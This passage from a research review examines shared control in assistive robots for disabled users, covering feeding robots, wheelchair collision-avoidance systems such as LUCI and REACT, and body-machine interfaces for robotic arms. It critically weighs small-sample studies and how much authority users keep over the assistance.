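Other groups broadly agree with Argall that people care about control, but their work gives less support to the idea that people want to hand over as little as possible. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries using an assistive robot. Gopinath and colleagues cite that study to support the point that user preference is one reason to share control instead of automating everything. Aman Behal, who co-wrote the 2012 study, still listed how much autonomy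 a robot should have among the field's unanswered questions a decade later in *Cyber Human Interaction* (Rupp and Behal, 2022).

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) examined what people with mobility impairments prefer in robot-assisted feeding. *SARI* also cites this study as evidence that users prefer shared autonomy to both extremes. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, summarize it more cautiously, saying that users do not uniformly prefer more autonomy and that their preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour fits the situation. On that reading, the study supports Argall's case for customization but not a general rule that the robot should do less.

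Gupta and colleagues' own work suggests that people can feel in control without giving any commands. They analysed comments from tests of two feeding robots that acted autonomously but responded to the person's behaviour. One used sensors on a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movement, and held back the next bite until the person seemed ready. Seventeen people, two of whom had motor impairments, compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them at fixed intervals. The other robot, tested with 26 unimpaired people, used a camera to judge comfort from facial expressions, head movement and gaze, and then adjusted how fast it approached and where it stopped.

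Fifteen comments about each robot concerned its responsiveness. Of these, 11 about the first robot and 13 about the second described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond. One of the two participants with impairments said they were in control of the meal because the robot stopped when they wanted it to. Participants reported a similar reduction in workload with the fixed-interval robot, but felt less in control of it. This suggests that the robot's unresponsiveness bothered them, rather than its autonomy.

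A few people still wanted to give an explicit signal and preferred the robot that waited for an open mouth, because they knew exactly how to control it. When the first robot failed to notice that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch it more closely, and some participants felt they had to hold unnaturally still. In the tests of the second robot, one person liked the adaptive version because it was faster and another because it was slower.

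These findings depend on how the researchers asked about control. Participants in the first study answered a direct question about which methods made them feel in control. Those in the second said only which version they would choose and why, and the researchers inferred a sense of control from their answers. One person coded the comments for each study, and some of the researchers had helped build the robots. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who rely on caregivers might tolerate more errors than people who can feed themselves, but two impaired participants are too few to test this.

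Feeling in control is also different from having authority. A feeding robot may correctly detect when its user wants a bite and still give them no reliable way to refuse one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such robots could be combined with an explicit safety override.

In *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia, used head movements to operate a mobile robot in his own home. Shared-control software helped align the gripper with objects but moved only certain joints. This reduced his task times and effort, and he still felt in control. He was the only participant and had taken part in many robotics studies, so other people might need more time to become comfortable with such help.

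### Small samples and short sessions

The arm-tuning experiment had only four participants with spinal cord injuries, too few to show what people with such injuries generally prefer. If each of the four had chosen more or less help by tossing a coin, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that they all made the same choice. More trials with the same four people would measure their behaviour more precisely but would provide little information about how much other people differ. Participants also had to be able to use a joystick, which excluded many of the people with severe impairments whom Argall expects to benefit most, including anyone who, like the participant in the 2020 study, had no control of their arms.

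Larger samples are possible, as in *Evaluating Assistive Technologies on a Trade Fair* (2024), which describes a test of shared control with 24 wheelchair users who had limited arm movement, recruited over four days at the REHACARE trade fair. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) appears to describe the same test and reports 81 measured trials. Sixteen people started with a head-controlled interface and eight with a joystick. However, visitors who volunteer at a trade fair may be unusually keen on new technology.

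Participants at the fair came to understand and accept the shared control better during sessions of about an hour. A preference recorded in the first few minutes may therefore reflect unfamiliarity as much as a lasting wish to keep control. A single session also cannot show how someone's need for help varies with pain and fatigue over a day, or whether they would still choose to do more themselves when preparing every meal.

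In *Robotic Assistance in Action*, Chung, Styler and colleagues (2023) instead studied how long-term owners of wheelchair-mounted robotic arms control them. These owners know what it is like to depend on a robotic arm every day, but their preferences may differ from those of people who tried one and gave it up.

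## Case studies and repeated sessions with users

Argall's group spread its latest wheelchair study over five sessions to see how the effects of assistance change over time. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm called REACT with four people who drive powered wheelchairs every day. REACT adds steering to a commercial safety system called LUCI.

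### How LUCI and REACT work

LUCI is an accessory for ordinary powered wheelchairs. It uses radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras to detect obstacles and drop-offs such as kerbs. Its software represents each command as a point in a circle, with the direction from the centre showing where the user wants to go and the distance showing how fast. It divides both this circle and the space around the chair into eight zones. Ten times a second, it sets limits on forward speed and turning in each zone, and it reduces any command that exceeds a limit to that limit. LUCI can slow or stop the chair, but it doesn't choose a new direction.

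According to the company's own white paper in Mobility Management (2021), LUCI stops before touching a detected stationary object about 95% of the time. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of about 4%, meaning the system sometimes holds the chair back when nothing is in the way.

REACT runs on top of LUCI and goes through these steps 40 times a second:

1. It averages LUCI's last ten speed limits for the user's direction, so that one noisy sensor reading doesn't trigger it.
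2. It checks whether the user wants to go faster than this average, and whether the average is below an engagement threshold. The threshold changes with the chair's speed so that REACT engages sooner when the chair is moving fast. Unless both conditions hold, REACT leaves the command alone, though LUCI may still reduce the speed.
3. If both hold, it considers 21 directions, six degrees apart, in a 120-degree cone centred on the user's direction.
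4. It scores each direction, adding points for a higher speed limit and subtracting points for a larger turn.
5. It sends the chair in the direction with the highest score, at the user's speed or the limit for that direction, whichever is lower.

The score is

score = 1.25 × speed limit − 50 × angle from the user's direction (in radians)

The paper has a plus sign in front of the angle term, which would reward the chair for turning away from where the user wants to go. But the text describes a score that favours directions close to the user's, so Loke and colleagues must have intended a minus sign.

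Suppose a user asks for a speed of 70 straight ahead, on a scale of 0 to 100. The limit straight ahead has been 20 for some time, which is low enough to engage REACT, and the limit is 80 at 24 degrees or more to the left. LUCI alone would let the chair go straight ahead at 20. REACT gives that direction a score of 25. An angle of 24 degrees is 0.42 radians, so the left turn scores 100 − 21, or about 79. Turning further left would lower the score without raising the limit. REACT therefore sends the chair 24 degrees to the left at a speed of 70.

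### Whether steering is a minimal intervention

Loke and colleagues call REACT minimal because it leaves the user's commands unchanged until one breaches a safety limit, but the change it then makes isn't necessarily small. In the example, LUCI keeps the user's direction and removes most of the speed, while REACT keeps the speed and changes the direction. Someone crossing a lobby would probably prefer REACT's response, but someone pulling up to a table would rather keep moving slowly towards it. REACT doesn't infer the user's goal, so it responds the same way in both cases.

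It can also turn the chair further than necessary. If the limit in the example were 100 at 30 degrees to the left, that direction would score about 99 and be chosen over the smaller turn, even though the user could already travel at 70 with that one. The group's earlier minimal-intervention software instead chose the safe command closest to the user's own. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that their weights put safety ahead of the user's direction and can make the steering more aggressive.

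Users can turn this help off. A dashboard button suspends both LUCI and REACT. According to Mobility Management, the suspension lasts 20 seconds, during which the chair has no protection against collisions or drop-offs. A separate button turns off only REACT, which stops the steering but keeps LUCI's speed limits. Participants chose how this button worked. With a manual toggle, REACT stays off until the user turns it back on. With the opt-out version, REACT is on by default, and pressing the button suspends it for 30 seconds.

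The company tells users in Mobility Management, "If you disagree with LUCI you win." A timed override gives them control only briefly. Someone who needs two minutes to line up beside a bed would have to press the opt-out button four times, which is a lot for a person who finds every press difficult. The researchers could move the controls to external switches that were easier to reach. The timer protects people who might forget to turn the assistance back on. But if being in charge includes being able to switch the assistance off, the manual toggle gives the user more authority.

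### Four drivers over five sessions

The four participants used different interfaces and had different impairments:

- P1, a 65-year-old man with ALS, used a joystick.
- P2, a 64-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck, used a sip-and-puff device.
- P3, a 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing, used a joystick with one hand and a sight cane with the other.
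- P4, a 54-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck, used a head array.

At the first visit, the researchers fitted the chair and recorded some unassisted driving. On each of three driving visits, participants did tasks without help, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together. The tasks included going through doorways, using a lift, backing into a tight space and docking beside a bed, all in a hospital where other patients were having physical therapy nearby. At a final visit, participants tried different REACT settings, chose their own tasks and gave interviews. P4 completed only one driving visit because the study's chair could not meet his seating needs, so he is not included in the table.

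Safety incidents include collisions, dangerous drop-offs and emergency stops by the experimenters. The skill score is a clinician's rating out of 100 on the Wheelchair Skills Test.

| | No help | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: safety incidents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| P2: safety incidents | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| P3: safety incidents | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| P1: skill score | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| P2: skill score | 84.0 | 88.9 | 96.0 |
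| P3: skill score | 49.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The clearest result is the drop in P3's incidents from 33 to 4 with LUCI and to 7 with REACT. The evidence that REACT improves on LUCI is much weaker. Even P2's drop from 9 incidents with LUCI to 3 with REACT is inconclusive, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven if the two systems were equally safe.

P2's skill score was seven points higher with REACT than with LUCI alone, while P3's was five points lower. These differences don't show in the average for the three drivers, which was 88.3 with REACT and 88.4 with LUCI.

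P3's own ratings were mixed. On a scale of 1 to 7, his comfort without help fell from 3 on the first driving visit to 2 on the third, while his comfort with REACT rose from 6 to 7. He was also more confident with REACT than without help (93.3 against 81.3 out of 100). Yet his rating for how often he would do such tasks in his own surroundings fell from 41.3 to 34.7. Loke and colleagues think the sudden changes of direction may have disoriented him because of his impaired vision. At the final visit, he preferred a setting that steered the chair less.

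P1 and P2 rated their comfort at 6 or 7 throughout. P2 and P3 said they understood the assistance better and were starting to change how they drove to take advantage of it. Much of this would not have shown up in a single session.

Participants also chose their own tasks. P2 drove the chair outdoors with REACT on, among people, cars and cracks in the pavement. P3 and P4 drove on a van ramp, which their caregivers normally do for them, and both said they were confident enough to try it only with assistance. Incident counts don't measure the value of being able to get into a van without someone else at the controls.

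Nicole Zaino, a co-author of the paper, works for LUCI Mobility, which makes LUCI and so has a stake in how it compares with unassisted driving. This matters because the incident count depends partly on when experimenters decided to stop the chair.

### Measuring disagreement

Loke and colleagues also measured human-autonomy disagreement, the difference in direction and size between the user's command and the command the assistance passed on. In the invented example, LUCI keeps the direction and cuts the speed by 71%, while REACT changes the direction by 24 degrees and keeps the speed.

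Even without assistance, this chair's hardware doesn't reproduce commands perfectly, and the resulting disagreement averaged 6 degrees in direction and 11% in size. Disagreement was generally greater with both kinds of assistance. REACT changed the direction of commands slightly more than LUCI did, as expected, but the two changed the size by similar amounts. REACT can preserve a user's speed by steering, but the study provides little evidence that it did so overall.

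High disagreement can frustrate users, but P2 and P3 were comfortable with the assistance despite it. In most types of task, they also gave fewer separate bursts of input when they had help, which suggests they had to make fewer corrections. Measuring disagreement is useful for finding where the machine overrode a user's input, but it can't show whether the user minded, because a 24-degree turn around a post counts the same as a 24-degree turn away from a friend.

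### A larger trial with experienced drivers

In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested similar assistance in Rennes, France. Their system slows the wheelchair near obstacles and steers it around those it approaches at an angle. Twenty-three experienced drivers completed each of three increasingly difficult circuits three times with assistance and three times without. The researchers did not tell the drivers, or the therapists who counted collisions, when the system was on.

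On the hardest circuit, the average number of collisions per driver fell from 2 to 0.65, and the share of drivers who collided at least once fell from 61% to 39%. The easier circuits showed no significant change. Assisted runs on the hardest circuit took about 3% longer, a statistically significant increase, although the paper's abstract concludes that the system does not reduce speed. Workload and driving skill did not change significantly.

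This study had more drivers than the REACT study and used blinded assessors, so it is better evidence that such systems reduce collisions on average. But results varied between drivers on the hardest circuit, where eleven had fewer collisions with assistance, seven had the same number, and five had more. Four of those five had no collisions without it. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each driver made only three runs in each condition, but the assistance may also have made driving harder for some people.

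Collision counts alone aren't enough to answer that question. P3's interview, impaired vision and preference for gentler steering at least suggest a reason why redirection might not suit someone. His case can't show how common the problem is, or even that his vision caused it, because he also differed from the other drivers in age, diagnosis and skill.

The French trial also left out the people who might benefit most. For ethical reasons, Leblong and colleagues recruited only people who could already drive without difficulty and excluded anyone who needed a specialized interface such as a chin control. In Argall's study, P1, a skilled joystick driver, most resembled their participants, and assistance made little difference to him. P2 and P3, who improved most, would not have qualified for the French trial.

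### Personalized help with a robotic arm

People also varied widely in the earlier tests of a robotic arm that corrected or blocked sip-and-puff commands that would lead to collisions. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues modeled each of their two participants' errors separately, using the same two kinds of test as the group's 2021 sip-and-puff study.

The first participant was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. The test of which input causes which movement confused her, which left the software with a noisy model of her behaviour. She still had no collisions when the software assisted her, possibly because it could block dangerous commands without inferring what she intended. Neither participant tried a version with a generic model, so the study can't show whether personalization helped.

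Nejati Javaremi and colleagues conclude that the system reduced cognitive load, but the evidence is thin. The first participant's workload score fell from 52.3 to 49.5, and the second's from 8.8 to 8.6. The difference between the two people was far larger than the effect of the assistance. The second participant, a 58-year-old man who enjoyed video games, reported almost no workload even though he collided with things often when he had no help. A robot that offered help only when he reported a high workload would not have helped him avoid those collisions.

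Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, later trained a neural network to infer the intended sip or puff from patterns in how people use the device over time. The network needs no information about the task or nearby objects. In a study with people who had spinal cord injuries, it reduced collisions, and participants found the robot easier and more intuitive to operate.

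### Withdrawing autonomy as the user learns

Argall and Mussa-Ivaldi are working on an interface that could eliminate mode switching. Motion sensors on the user's body turn shoulder, arm or head movements into commands for a robotic arm, with enough separate signals to control all six ways the robot's hand can move or turn.

AIhub's *#ICML2020 invited talk* (2020), a report on a lecture by Argall, describes the aim of having the robot start with high autonomy and give up control as the person becomes more proficient, until the person controls the arm completely. The plan in Northwestern University's *Robot Machine Learning for Human Motor Learning* also includes using machine learning to help decide when to give the user another direction to control. The group's studies have so far tested parts of this plan.

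Lee, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploratory Multi-Session Study of Learning High-Dimensional Body-Machine Interfacing*, started without any autonomy. Ten uninjured people used a body-machine interface for about two hours a day on five consecutive days. One group controlled the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and the other controlled its joints directly. The joint group did better at household tasks on the first day, but only the hand group became significantly faster and more successful by the fifth. In the final reaching test, nobody got within the 1 cm and about 1 degree required to fully reach a target. Lee, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2022) conclude in a longer account of the study, *Learning to Control Complex Robots Using High-Dimensional Body-Machine Interfaces*, that a subset of uninjured people can learn to use the interface.

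Thompson, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2024), in *An Evolution of Assistive Robot Control to Meet End-User Ability*, tried withdrawing autonomy with one uninjured 45-year-old man. After a calibration session, he practised for 12 sessions in four blocks of three. He controlled three directions in the first block and gained another in each later block. Within each block, the researchers reduced the weight of the robot's commands in a linear blend with his from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0. They followed this fixed schedule instead of having an algorithm judge when he was ready.

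The participant reached targets in every session, but generally found it harder to give the commands he intended as he controlled more directions. Neylon, Thompson and colleagues report in *Navigating Adaptive Design* (2024) that he reached targets consistently with three directions, even without autonomy, but less consistently with six. By the end of a block, his success rate without autonomy was similar to his rate at the start, when the robot had supplied most of the command, which suggests that he was learning. But nobody did the same amount of practice without the robot's help, so the result can't show that withdrawing autonomy gradually was a better way to learn.

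For people with spinal cord injuries, the first problem was getting the interface to work reliably. *A Customizable Fitting Protocol for the Body-Machine Interface* (Neylon, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes 17 sessions with a 68-year-old man who had a spinal cord injury high in the neck. The team began with largely preset sensor positions and movements. Three of the eight sessions with this arrangement ended before he could use the robot, because the software could not reliably translate his movements into commands. After a clinical assessment of what he could do, the team switched to movements of his head and left hand, and none of the next nine sessions failed.

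His body had also changed during the study. The three failed sessions came when a gap in physical therapy had reduced his range of movement, so the new fitting may not explain all of the improvement. Comparing the robot's directions of motion suggests that the fitting did help. The same head movement controlled left-right motion in both arrangements, and that motion worked well throughout. He used new movements for the other two directions that the researchers compared, and in those the robot's path came about 45% closer to the ideal in the first session after the change. With only three reaches per direction, that improvement was not statistically significant.

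The group has since used a more formal version of the fitting procedure in 67 sessions with eight people, and no session failed. These results concern whether the interface fits the user. In the arm task that Neylon and colleagues analysed, the software let the robot move in only one direction at a time, and there was no autonomous assistance to withdraw. None of these studies tested whether a person with a spinal cord injury can gradually take over control of all six directions from the robot.
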